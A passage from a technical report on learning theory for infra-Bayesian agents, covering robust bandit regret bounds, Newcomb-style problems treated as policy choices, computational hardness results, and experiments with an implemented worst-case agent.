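The case for DDT depends on agents being able to learn imprecise beliefs from experience. Since 2024, Kosoy and two co-authors have proved that agents can do this in many problems that consist of separate rounds, and have bounded the reward agents lose while learning. For one class of these problems, there is also an algorithm with a practical guarantee on its running time.

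### The robust bandit

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and gets a reward. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a version in which a hypothesis only partly specifies what each option does. Later papers call it the robust bandit. A hypothesis h gives each option x a credal set h(x) of probability distributions over outcomes. One hypothesis, h*, is true, and the learner doesn't know which. Each round has four steps:

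1. The learner picks an option x.
2. An adversary, who sees x, picks any distribution in h*(x).
3. Chance draws an outcome y from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner gets the reward r(x, y), where r is a function it knows.

The adversary's choices can depend on everything that happened in earlier rounds and don't have to follow a fixed rule. The adversary stands for whatever the hypothesis leaves out, so it may be a hostile opponent, a bystander or the weather.

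In one of Kosoy's examples, a city chooses the timing of its traffic lights every day. The expected number of leisure trips from one district is constant, but nobody can predict how the residents will divide them between the beach and the cinema, and the division may depend on the lights. A hypothesis specifies the expected total and leaves the division open.

The value of an option is the lowest expected reward that the true hypothesis allows, and the benchmark V* is the value of the best option:

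v(x) = min over P in h*(x) of the expected reward r(x, y) when y follows P

V* = max over x of v(x)

regret after T rounds = T · V* − the learner's expected total reward

V* is usually called the maximin value. If the adversary does less harm than the hypothesis allows, the learner can receive more than V* per round, and its regret is then negative.

### Why the benchmark is not the best choice in hindsight

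Researchers who study adversaries in bandit problems usually compare the learner with the single option that would have earned the most over the same rounds. With k options, a learner can keep this regret to the order of √(kT), which is fine when k is small. (Here and below, "of order" ignores constants and logarithmic factors.)

Suppose instead that every episode consists of 20 choices between left and right, and that one secret sequence out of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn nothing. In hindsight, the secret sequence would have earned 1 in every episode, but the learner has to try about half a million sequences, on average, to find it. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a proof that regret measured in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode, and uses the maximin value to avoid this result.

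The maximin value avoids this problem by setting a lower benchmark for the learner. If the true hypothesis leaves the secret sequence open, the guaranteed reward is 0, so a learner that never finds the sequence has no regret. If there is a separate hypothesis for each sequence, the true one guarantees a reward of 1, and the learner again needs about half a million attempts. Kosoy describes the weaker benchmark as the tradeoff for making weaker assumptions.

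Predictors are not what makes hindsight unsuitable, because a hindsight benchmark that includes the predictor's response to each option also favours one-boxing.

### Newcomb's problem as a choice between policies

Appel and Kosoy let an option be a whole policy for one episode, as well as a single action. The outcome of a policy is everything that happens in that episode. A hypothesis then gives each policy its own credal set, so what happens can depend on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. Such a hypothesis has the same form as the FDT kernel K, except that it has a set of distributions for each policy and K has only one.

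Newcomb's problem has two deterministic policies. The table compares two hypotheses about the predictor, using the usual dollar payoffs. The first is the Matching hypothesis from the previous section. The second allows the predictor's accuracy to vary from round to round in any way within certain limits.

| Hypothesis | Option | Chance that box B is full | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | one-box | exactly 99% | $990,000 |
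| Matching | two-box | exactly 1% | $11,000 |
| Varying | one-box | between 90% and 100% | $900,000 |
| Varying | two-box | between 0% and 20% | $1,000 |

A learner with low regret one-boxes in almost every round under either hypothesis. Under Matching, each credal set contains a single distribution, so this is an ordinary bandit problem and an ordinary learner would also one-box. The learner succeeds there because the hypothesis ties the contents of the box to the chosen option. Imprecision matters only under Varying, where no fixed probability is correct but the learner can still count on about $900,000 a round.

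The difference between the two contributions is clearer in Bell and colleagues' version, where one box holds 5, the second holds either 10 or nothing, and the predictor knows only the agent's probability p of one-boxing. If the learner's options are the two actions and it chooses between them at random, the second box can be empty when it one-boxes. Since p may also change over time, the true hypothesis guarantees 0 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing. A learner with imprecise beliefs would be satisfied with 5 a round, which is also what ordinary reward learners get when they settle on the ratifiable policy. If the learner's options are instead the values of p, each option earns 5 + 5p a round on average, and the best one, always one-boxing, earns 10.

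Treating policies as options also helps in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, where DDT gives a tie or worse. A learner that tries each of the four policies for an episode finds that the two that leave the $1,000 when the other box is full earn $1,000,000, and the other two earn $1,000 or nothing. A robust bandit's hypothesis takes the policy as an input, whereas a DDT agent's belief covers only the agent's observed actions, which don't always reveal its policy.

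In repeated counterfactual mugging, the learner compares the policy of paying after tails, worth $4,950 an episode, with the policy of refusing, worth nothing. It adopts one before the toss and keeps to it, so it never has to decide again after seeing tails and doesn't need the infra-Bayesian update rule to stay consistent.

This approach gives the learner more options to evaluate, since there are usually far more policies than actions. If the predictor's responses to different policies could be unrelated, no learner could do better than trying the policies one by one. A useful theorem therefore has to assume some structure that lets the learner infer something about other policies from the results of one.

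### Optimism about hypotheses, pessimism within them

Kosoy assumes a linear structure. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy, and a limited number of unknown parameters determine the equations for every option. Her algorithm, IUCB, keeps a list of hypotheses that are still plausible and repeats the following cycle:

1. Find the plausible hypothesis with the highest maximin value.
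2. Play that hypothesis's best option repeatedly and average the outcomes.
3. Stop once the average is precise enough to narrow the list substantially.
4. Remove the hypotheses that don't fit the average, and begin again.

The learner follows the most optimistic hypothesis it has not ruled out, but assumes the worst about anything that hypothesis does not specify. If the hypothesis is right about the option it recommends, the learner gets at least the reward it expected. That expected reward is at least V* as long as the true hypothesis has not been ruled out. If the reward is lower than expected, the outcomes contradict the hypothesis and the learner can rule it out.

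Kosoy proved that IUCB's regret is at most of order

R · Z² · W^(5/6) · √T / S

where Z is the number of parameters, W is the number of equations, and R measures how large the parameters can be after a suitable rescaling. (A further term doesn't grow in proportion to any power of T.) The number of options doesn't appear, and there can be infinitely many. Since regret grows as √T, average regret per round shrinks as 1/√T, so the learner needs a hundred times as many rounds to reduce it to a tenth.

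S measures how steeply the equations cut through the space of possible outcomes. Suppose the possible average outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and a hypothesis restricts them to a line. If the line passes through the centre, moving it by 0.01 hardly changes which outcomes are possible. If it passes 0.99 from the centre, the segment inside the disc has length 0.28, and moving the line outward by 0.01 reduces that segment to a single point. A small error in the learner's estimate of the line can then cause a large error in the worst case.

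IUCB learns much faster on problems with a gap, where the predictions of any wrong hypothesis that would mislead the learner differ from the truth by at least some fixed amount. On these problems, its regret grows only as the logarithm of T.

Kosoy also proved that learning can be much slower when hypotheses use inequalities instead of equations. If a hypothesis restricts the average outcome only to one side of a plane, regret can grow at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the option space. This is √T for D = 5 but T^0.9 for D = 21, and the exponent approaches 1 as D increases. An inequality such as "box B is full at least 90% of the time" causes no trouble in Newcomb's problem, which has only two options, but a learner with a large space of options may learn very slowly if it relies on inequalities.

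### How much exploration is worth its cost

To cover any set of hypotheses, not just linear ones, Appel and Kosoy adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. The coefficient measures how much reward a learner must risk losing even when it balances earning and exploring well.

Suppose the learner has an estimate of what each option would produce. It draws its next option from a distribution p. It should worry about hypotheses that fit the estimate on the options it is likely to try but offer a much better reward on some other option, because it could go on believing the estimate without ever finding the better option. The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient is

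min over p, max over μ, of E[best maximin value under M − reward of option a under the estimate]

where a is drawn from p, M is a hypothesis drawn with weights μ that add up to at most 1, and μ must satisfy

E[squared distance from the estimate to M on option a] ≤ ε²

The distance is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. Appel and Kosoy measure it in one direction, so it is 0 whenever the estimate lies inside the hypothesis's credal set. The coefficient is "fuzzy" because a hypothesis slightly beyond the limit still counts, but with less weight. For example, a hypothesis at a squared distance of 2ε² can have a weight of one half.

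For example, suppose that in Newcomb's problem the estimate agrees with Matching, and the only other hypothesis is Generous, under which box B is full 99% of the time whatever the agent does. If Generous is true, two-boxing is worth $991,000, so an agent that always one-boxes loses $1,000 a round and never finds out. Let ε be 0.001, which is roughly what the algorithm would use for six million rounds. If the agent never two-boxes, the coefficient is $1,000. Under the best choice of p, the agent two-boxes about once in 28,000 rounds. This costs about $35 a round if Matching is true, since two-boxing then loses $979,000 each time. It also makes Generous easy to distinguish from Matching, so the weight on Generous falls to about 3.5% and adds another $35. The coefficient is therefore about $70.

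The algorithm, which Appel and Kosoy also adapted from Foster and colleagues, recalculates the best p in every round. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, as it does in this example for small ε, regret is at most of order √T. If it shrinks as √ε, the bound is of order T^(3/4), and if it shrinks as the cube root of ε, T^(5/6). These upper bounds assume a good estimator. Appel and Kosoy also proved lower bounds. These don't match the upper bounds, but they imply that if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1.

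### Estimates from a prediction market

Imprecise hypotheses make estimation harder because an estimate can fit the true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an option pays at least 0.7, the option in fact pays 0.8, and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. Because 0.9 is also at least 0.7, no amount of evidence for the hypothesis will correct the prediction.

Appel and Kosoy's estimator solves this with a simulated prediction market, an idea they took partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some wealth. Another bettor, the pessimist, bets that the market overestimates the reward, and a further bettor prevents division by zero. The algorithm sets the odds so that the total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The bettor for a true hypothesis profits when the odds fall outside that hypothesis's credal set, and the pessimist profits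 when the odds are too optimistic. Neither can hold more than the total wealth, so the market can't keep making either kind of error.

The total inaccuracy over all rounds is at most ln(2n/δ), where n is the number of hypotheses and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With δ = 1%, this bound is about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and 19 for a million, so it grows slowly as hypotheses are added. Over T rounds, the learner's overestimates of its reward add up to at most order √T.

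This theory improved the bound for linear problems from Z² to Z. It also produced a bound for robust Markov decision processes, in which the next state and reward follow some distribution in a credal set that depends on the step, the state and the action. If there are H steps in an episode, S states and A actions, regret over T episodes is of order

H · √(S³ · A · T)

The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). As an example of the newer bound, a problem with 10 steps, 10 states and 2 actions has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, too many to try one by one, but the bound doesn't depend on that number. If the total reward of an episode is at most about 1, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound becomes informative after about 200,000 episodes, when the average regret it allows drops below 1. After 20 million episodes, the average is at most about 0.1.

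The learner can do this because what it observes under one policy is also evidence about every other policy that takes the same action in the same state. This no longer holds when a predictor responds to the whole policy. To apply the theorem to such a problem, one would have to describe the predictor through states and actions, for example by giving the highest possible reward when the agent contradicts a prediction. Giving that reward is the finite version of Nirvana, and it has the weaknesses already described.

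Appel and Kosoy's algorithm also draws its option at random, and the theorem assumes that the environment responds to the option drawn. A predictor who knows the algorithm's probabilities but can't foresee the draw would fill box B almost every time for a learner that rarely two-boxes. The learner would then find from its rare experiments that two-boxing pays more, as ordinary reward learners do. The learner could avoid this by including the probabilities themselves among its options, or by choosing its options without random draws, as IUCB does.

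The larger difficulty is computing time. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm has to optimise over distributions on options, and the options may be policies. They call it computationally inefficient, and leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret of order √T for robust Markov decision processes. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input.)

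### A learner that runs in polynomial time

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found such an algorithm for a special case of the linear problem. The options and the outcomes each form a ball, in any number of dimensions, and the reward is a linear function of both. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the option x to the average outcome y:

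C·y + B·x + d = 0

The learner doesn't know the matrices B and C or the vector d. Kosoy and Pathak also require that the solutions not merely touch the edge of the ball, a condition that S measures.

Newcomb's problem with a predictor who reads probabilities fits this format. Let x be the probability of one-boxing, and let y be 1 if the opaque box is full and 0 if empty. The average reward is 10y + 5(1 − x), and the true hypothesis is that the average of y equals x. A learner with low regret therefore moves x towards 1 and earns nearly 10 a round. This example doesn't need imprecise beliefs, because the hypothesis gives an exact chance of a full box for each x. In higher dimensions, the equations can leave some directions free, and the adversary chooses the outcome in those directions.

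Kosoy and Pathak first present a simpler learner with regret of order T^(2/3). It works with the combined vector w = (1, x, y). The true equations confine the average of w to a flat subspace L that passes through the origin, and the learner's task is to find enough of L to choose well. If there were no noise, each new average would reveal a direction of L exactly. Because there is noise, the learner instead represents what it knows by an ellipsoid, starting with a tiny ball and stretching it as evidence comes in. It divides the T rounds into blocks of n rounds and does the following in each block:

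1. For every option x, list the outcomes y for which (1, x, y) lies inside the ellipsoid. These are the average outcomes that the learner currently considers possible.
2. If some option has no possible outcomes, choose that option, since the learner knows too little about it. Otherwise choose the option whose worst possible outcome gives the highest reward.
3. Play the chosen option for all n rounds and average the outcomes.
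4. If the vector for this average lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid in that direction. Otherwise leave it unchanged.

A small ellipsoid leaves out many possible bad outcomes, so the learner overestimates the value of its options. When the average falls inside the ellipsoid, the option did about as well as the learner expected, so at least about as well as V*. Averaging over n rounds leaves an error of order 1/√n per round, so the regret for such a block is of order √n.

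When the average falls outside, the block may cost as much as order n, but the learner gains information. Each stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, and the ellipsoid stays close to L, so this can happen only about log n times. The total regret is therefore of order

n + T/√n

which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, this means 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds. The two terms are then 10,000 each, whereas √T would be only 1,000.

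The adversary can hide part of L by never using certain directions, but this doesn't matter because the learner loses reward only through outcomes that occur.

The better algorithm doesn't wait until the end of a block to find out that an option is bad. It replaces the sharp edge of the ellipsoid with a penalty that grows as outcomes get further from what the learner has seen, and it checks the average after every round. A very surprising average ends the block within a few rounds, while a slightly surprising one has to persist for longer. This lowers the regret to order √T. No algorithm can improve on that except by constants and logarithms, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already require it. (Kosoy and Pathak disclose that an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, found the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T when they gave it their notes.)

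In both algorithms, choosing an option takes the most computation, because the learner has to find the best of infinitely many worst cases. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite each worst case as a maximum, which turns the step into a single maximisation. This problem is still not convex, so ordinary methods could stop at a solution that is only locally best. But it has a fixed number of quadratic constraints, and Daniel Bienstock had already found a polynomial-time method for such problems.

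### Small changes that make the problem intractable

The balls are essential to this result. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several similar problems are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

| Change to the linear problem | Result |
|---|---|
| The outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) | NP-hard |
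| The options form a simplex | still tractable, since it reduces to finitely many options |
| The options form a general polytope | NP-hard |
| The equations are trilinear in option, outcome and hypothesis | NP-hard |

The first result is the most troubling for the problems in this report. When an experiment has finitely many possible outcomes, the probability distributions over them form a simplex, so the most natural general description of a predictor's behaviour falls under the hard case. Efficient learners may still exist for particular families of these problems. For instance, a standard bandit algorithm is enough when there are only a few options.

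In all three hard cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find its best option. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where this planning step is easy but learning is still hard. They leave open which further assumptions would help, and whether their methods extend to the broader setting of Appel and Kosoy.

### Low regret can coexist with obvious mistakes

All of these theorems show that the learner gets at least about as much as some true hypothesis guarantees. This can be a weak result. Suppose that in each round the learner loses nothing if it plays X and 1 if it plays Y. It also loses 10 whenever it observes a 1 and nothing when it observes a 0, and its actions don't affect the observations. It should play X. But consider a learner that plays Y for as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to X as soon as the pattern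 breaks.

If the observations come from a fair coin, the pattern soon breaks, and the habit adds about 2 to the learner's total loss. A hypothesis that places no constraint on the observations allows a loss of 10 every round. If the observations alternate forever, the learner loses an average of 6 a round when it could have lost only 5. Because 6 is less than the 10 that hypothesis allows, the learner's regret under it is negative. The learner therefore has low regret under both hypotheses even though it makes the same mistake forever.

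A more informative hypothesis can rule out such a mistake without describing the world completely. Suppose a 1 appears in exactly those rounds whose number isn't divisible by a square greater than 1, about 60.8% of them, and the learner plays Y whenever it sees this pattern. It loses about 7.08 a round. Now add the hypothesis that rounds whose number is divisible by 4 or 9 always show a 0 and that anything can happen in the others. Under this hypothesis, an agent that plays X sees a 1 in at most two thirds of rounds, so it loses at most 6.67 a round on average. Playing Y on this pattern now gives the learner positive regret, so any learner with low regret under this hypothesis has to avoid doing so. The hypothesis repeats every 36 rounds, so an episode of that length is enough to express it.

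Appel and Kosoy generalise this point. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and a learner with low regret for all of them earns at least about as much as the most favourable one guarantees. Their bounds, like Kosoy's earlier one, also show how quickly this happens. But they still allow the first kind of mistake. When the world offers more reward than any of the learner's hypotheses guarantees, the learner can fail to get the extra reward and still satisfy the bound.

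For example, suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, and the best guarantee among its hypotheses is a reward of 0.5 a round. If good weather that it can't explain raises its reward to 0.8, it can touch the stove, lose 0.2, and still get 0.6. An obvious remedy is to add a hypothesis that unexplained events lower its reward by no more than a certain amount on average. But that average has to be taken over some time frame, and if good and bad runs keep getting longer, the hypothesis will eventually fail for any fixed frame.

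An algorithm can behave better than its regret bound requires. IUCB would touch the stove only if doing so were the best action under the most optimistic hypothesis it had not ruled out. That seems a sensible reason to experiment, but this restriction comes from IUCB's design, and another algorithm with the same bound might not have it.

Ordinary Bayesian learners may also cope better with unmodelled events than the argument for imprecise beliefs implies. In 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane studied Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian method that gives some weight to every computable pattern and more to simple ones. They proved that a version of it learns that every second bit is 0 even when the bits in between follow no computable pattern. They left open whether it would learn that every second bit is 0 with probability 80%. The method is uncomputable, so it isn't a practical alternative to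 the market estimator.

### One long life

The bounds apply to an agent that faces the same kind of episode many times. But a person or a deployed AI system has one continuous life, in which early choices affect what is possible later. Treating that whole life as a single episode doesn't help, because T is then 1 and the agent can lose everything in that episode.

The theorems cover counterfactual mugging if it comes up often and the learner can try a policy for a full episode at a time. They don't cover an agent that meets Omega once, after years of unrelated experience, and must infer from that experience that paying is the better policy. They also don't cover an Omega whose payments depend on what the agent would do over many episodes, unless a hypothesis about single episodes happens to guarantee a good reward.

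Hypotheses in a robust bandit can't link one episode to the next, which also protects the learner from false promises of later reward. Suppose a coded message in the observations promises a thousand good rounds if the agent accepts a small loss until round 1,000. At round 1,000 the good rounds don't arrive, and a new message makes the same promise for round 10,000. An agent whose prior favours such promises could spend a large part of its life complying, even if its beliefs are imprecise. A robust bandit learner would not comply, because it has no hypothesis in which a sacrifice now brings a gain in a later episode. For the same reason, it could not learn to save or invest across episodes.

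The guarantee is worthless if the environment contains a trap, such as a button that reduces every future reward to zero. The credal sets in a robust bandit don't change with the history, so a true hypothesis must allow a reward of zero for every option in every round. The maximin value is then zero, so a learner that presses the button in the first round has no regret, even though it could have earned good rewards forever by never pressing it.

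Learnability has been proved for an agent that lives a single endless life, assuming that the world has finitely many hidden states and that the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does. Under these assumptions, the agent's average regret goes to zero as its horizon grows, but the proof doesn't show how fast. An agent that can be destroyed violates the second assumption, and neither ordinary nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a settled account of what it would mean for such an agent to learn well.

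## The first implemented agent and the price of worst-case choice

Aryal and colleagues have built a working infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on small problems. They describe it in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a 2026 workshop paper, and call it the first proof of concept for such an agent. One of their experiments measures how much worse the agent does because of its caution when the world turns out to be safe.

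### How the agent works

An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many affine measures, but the agent stores only the corners of the set. Scores are linear, so the lowest score always occurs at a corner, just as the lowest point of a tilted box is one of its corners. The update rule is also linear and never creates new corners, so the agent needs to update only the ones it has.

The agent can combine hypotheses in two ways, and can nest one inside the other. A classical mixture averages them using prior weights, as a Bayesian would. A Knightian mixture has no weights and counts only the worst hypothesis. Classical mixtures can require a lot of computation because each corner of the mixture combines one corner from every hypothesis. Ten hypotheses with two corners each produce up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners in a classical mixture, but at most 20 in a Knightian one.

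In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It calculates the worst-case expected reward of every policy on a grid, such as one-boxing with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. It chooses the policy with the highest worst case and draws an action from it. The simulated environment receives both the action and the policy, so a predictor can respond to the policy.
3. It updates every corner on what it observes and rescales the result.

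As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a belief with a single affine measure and compared it with an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits. Both agents started with the same uniform prior over the same hypotheses. With matched random seeds, their regret curves were identical. This is good evidence that the code works, but it doesn't test imprecise beliefs, because the agent had none.

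### A guaranteed 0.4

In the second experiment, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round, and an adversary may be choosing them. The agent knows only the ranges. The worst-case expected reward is 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so the agent always pulls arm 2 and gets at least 0.4 a round on average.

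Each Bayesian agent in this experiment is certain of one combination of probabilities. An agent certain that the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 always pulls arm 1. At worst, it gets 0.3 when it could have had 0.8, a regret of 0.5 a round. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret is at most 0.3 a round, when it gets 0.4 and could have had 0.7.

These Bayesians are weak baselines. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would also pull arm 2, since it would expect 0.6 from arm 2 and 0.5 from arm 1. But they argue that a Bayesian needs a prior, which the ranges alone don't provide.

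The infra-Bayesian agent never switches to arm 1, however high arm 1's reward is. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent switches. But an agent can switch arms and still keep the guarantee. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a forum post, gives a proof for a simpler learner that pulls whichever arm has had the higher average reward so far and tries the other arm less and less often.

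Suppose arm 2 always pays 0.4 on average, while arm 1 pays 0.7 for 1,000 rounds and then drops to 0.3. The simpler learner stays with arm 1 for about 3,000 more rounds and switches when its average from that arm has fallen to 0.4. The adversary has fooled it, but it has still averaged about 0.4 a round. If arm 1 never drops, the learner keeps earning 0.7. In the long run, it has the same guarantee as the cautious agent and sometimes earns more.

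### Newcomb's problem with everything supplied

In the third experiment, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes with probability p. A predictor with accuracy α reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability

q = (2α − 1) · p + (1 − α)

A perfect predictor (α = 1) predicts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent one-boxes. A predictor with α = 0.5 guesses. On average, the agent gets 10q from the opaque box and 1 − p from the transparent one, which adds up to

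10q + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + (20α − 11) · p

This rises with p when 20α is greater than 11, so the best policy always one-boxes if α is above 0.55 and always two-boxes if it is below. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. In the simulations, the agent consistently chose the best policy.

This test shows very little about infra-Bayesianism. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the formula for q, so it had nothing to learn. Each policy also had only one probability distribution over outcomes, so its worst case was the same as its average. The agent therefore searched a grid of policies using the FDT kernel K it was given, and an FDT agent with the same K would have run the same search.

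The agent also found the best policies in the coordination game and Death in Damascus, including a version where one city is better than the other. Softmax learners can find those policies too, without knowing the payoffs in advance.

Aryal and colleagues write that an evidential agent also one-boxes but misunderstands the causal structure, whereas their agent chooses the optimal action "for the correct reason". The experiment can't support this claim, because the agent's formula links its policy to the prediction without specifying whether the link is causal, logical or merely correlational. An evidential agent that treated its policy as evidence would calculate the same numbers. Showing a difference would require testing the agent on a problem where the two theories recommend different actions, such as XOR blackmail or counterfactual mugging.

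In a harder version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's only hypothesis is that the predictor's accuracy, α, lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1. Always one-boxing then has a worst case of 5, when the predictor guesses at random, and always two-boxing has a worst case of 1, when the predictor is perfect. If the agent instead one-boxes at random half the time, α cancels out and the expected payoff is always 5.5. This is the highest possible worst case, so the agent chooses this policy even when the predictor is perfect and always one-boxing would get it 10.

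The agent would do the same for any range that extends above and below 0.55. A Bayesian that considered every accuracy between 0.5 and 1 equally likely would one-box and expect 7.5.

### A bandit with a trap

The fourth experiment has both learning and imprecision. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, these are the only rewards. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. The regret figures imply that this happens on 1% of pulls and that each run lasts 100 rounds. A pull of that arm is then worth 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 on average, which is 9.6 less than the other arm.

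The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm gives more reward, but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents assign probabilities to both. Greedy Bayesians choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Others use Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting as if it were true. Regret here is how much less reward an agent gets than it would by following the best policy with full knowledge of its world.

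| Share of risky worlds | Agent (its prior for "risky") | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian (none) | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian (99%) | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling (99%) | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian (1%) | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling (1%) | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
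| 1% | infra-Bayesian (none) | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian (1%) | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling (1%) | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's worst case is always a risky world, so it looks for the arm that gives a reward less often and stays with it. In mostly risky worlds, its median regret of 9.6 amounts to a single pull of the trapped arm. The greedy Bayesian that is 99% sure the world is safe keeps pulling the trapped arm until a catastrophe changes its belief, and in about a third of runs no catastrophe happens within the 100 rounds.

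In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution makes it lose almost everything it could have gained from learning which arm is better. Its median regret of 39.6 means it spent 99 of the 100 rounds on the worse arm. The agent still met the standard of the regret theorems, because its hypothesis guaranteed an average of 0.3 a round and it got about that much.

The Bayesian that did so badly had an extreme prior, with odds on a risky world that were wrong by a factor of nearly 10,000. A greedy Bayesian avoids the trap if it gives a risky world a probability above 4%. The 1% chance of a catastrophe in such a world then brings the expected value of the higher-reward arm below 0.7 − 0.04 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 0.3. A Bayesian that started at 50% would therefore have behaved like the infra-Bayesian agent in both kinds of world.

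Avoiding the trap also increases average regret if risky worlds are rare enough. When 1% of worlds are risky, always pulling the higher-reward arm has an average regret of 0.01 × 9.6 = 0.096 a round, even counting the catastrophes. The cautious policy of always pulling the other arm has an average regret of 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, about four times as much.

Minimising the worst-case regret, another well-known rule for choosing without probabilities, would hardly help. An agent that knew which arm paid more would pull that arm only 4% of the time. (Kosoy notes that one can reduce this rule to the worst-case rule by letting the hypotheses depend on the agent's utility function.)

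### Would such an agent ever get out of bed?

Readers of Kosoy and Appel's first posts worried that worst-case choice would make an agent paralysed or paranoid. One pointed out that a person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody chooses policies by how well they would work if that happened. Another imagined an agent that understands all of physics except one particle, which it would have to treat as hostile. If someone analysed data about the particle on an insecure computer, the agent would assume that a hostile superintelligence had taken over the computer and might blow up the laboratory in response.

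A third reader wondered whether the agent would burn all the fuel it could find so that no hidden enemy could use it. If the agent knew only that the next chess position would be legal, every move would look equally bad, because any move might be followed by checkmate.

Kosoy's main reply is that the agent has a prior over many imprecise hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one. One hypothesis might put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this limit holds. In her view, the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. The same reply applies to the particle, because the agent doesn't begin with complete ignorance about everything it can't yet explain.

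How much a hypothesis constrains the world also matters. Appel compared two hypotheses about a coin whose tosses an agent must predict. If the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, the agent can learn the bias and do well even in the worst case. If an adversary can choose a new bias before every toss, past tosses don't help the agent predict the next one. The interval bandit is a problem of the second kind, so the agent there had nothing to learn. The chess player is paralysed because its only hypothesis rules out almost nothing.

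Unavoidable doom makes no difference to the comparison between policies, so a disaster that leaves the agent only a little to gain hardly affects its choices. Suppose a meteor might kill an agent that is playing a bandit game. Playing is worth 1 if the meteor misses and 0 if it hits, while saying goodbye to friends is worth 0.1 either way. If the agent gives 95% weight to an ordinary game and 5% to a hypothesis under which the meteor may hit, playing scores 0.95 and saying goodbye scores 0.1, so it plays. It would say goodbye only if it had no probability estimate at all for the meteor, because it would then judge playing by its worst case, which is 0.

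Fuel is different because burning it might actually help against an enemy. Appel worked out that the agent leaves the fuel alone if

(weight of the ordinary hypothesis) × (what burning the fuel would cost there) > (weight of the hostile hypothesis) × (what burning it would save there)

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser makes the same kind of comparison. This is a good answer to the charge of paranoia, but only if the agent has sensible weights.

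In the trap bandit, the trap is an avoidable disaster, so it doesn't drop out of the comparison. Suppose the agent knows which arm gives more reward, and we add a second hypothesis that the world is definitely safe. The agent then pulls that arm only if the second hypothesis has a weight above 96%, since otherwise the worst case under the first hypothesis outweighs the extra reward. This is equivalent to the Bayesian's 4% threshold. The prior removes the excessive caution, but only by giving the agent something close to a probability that the world is safe, which it was supposed to do without.

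### Is information worth anything?

A question in the forum discussion *is infra bayesianism applicable to value learning* suggests a less obvious kind of paralysis, in which an agent that always expects the worst might see no point in finding out more. The question was about an AI system that is uncertain about what people value, but the trap bandit has the same problem.

Suppose the agent knows which arm pays more and can buy a test that reveals whether the world is safe. Without the test, it pulls the worse arm and gets 30 over 100 rounds. With the test, it gets 70 in a safe world and 30 in a risky one, minus the price. The worst case with the test is 30 minus the price, so the agent refuses to pay anything, even though the test could bring it an extra 40.

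Here a prior helps at much lower weights, so the agent doesn't have to be nearly sure that the world is safe before it investigates. If it gives a weight of 10% to the hypothesis that the world is definitely safe, the test adds 0.1 × 40 = 4 to its score, and it will give up as much as 4 to run the test.

The same discussion includes an argument for pessimism. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overestimated, a problem called the optimizer's curse. Judging options by a lower bound counteracts this. But the writer also finds the worst-case rule more pessimistic than most people are. Things we don't understand usually bring good luck as well as bad, and they are seldom designed to hurt us.

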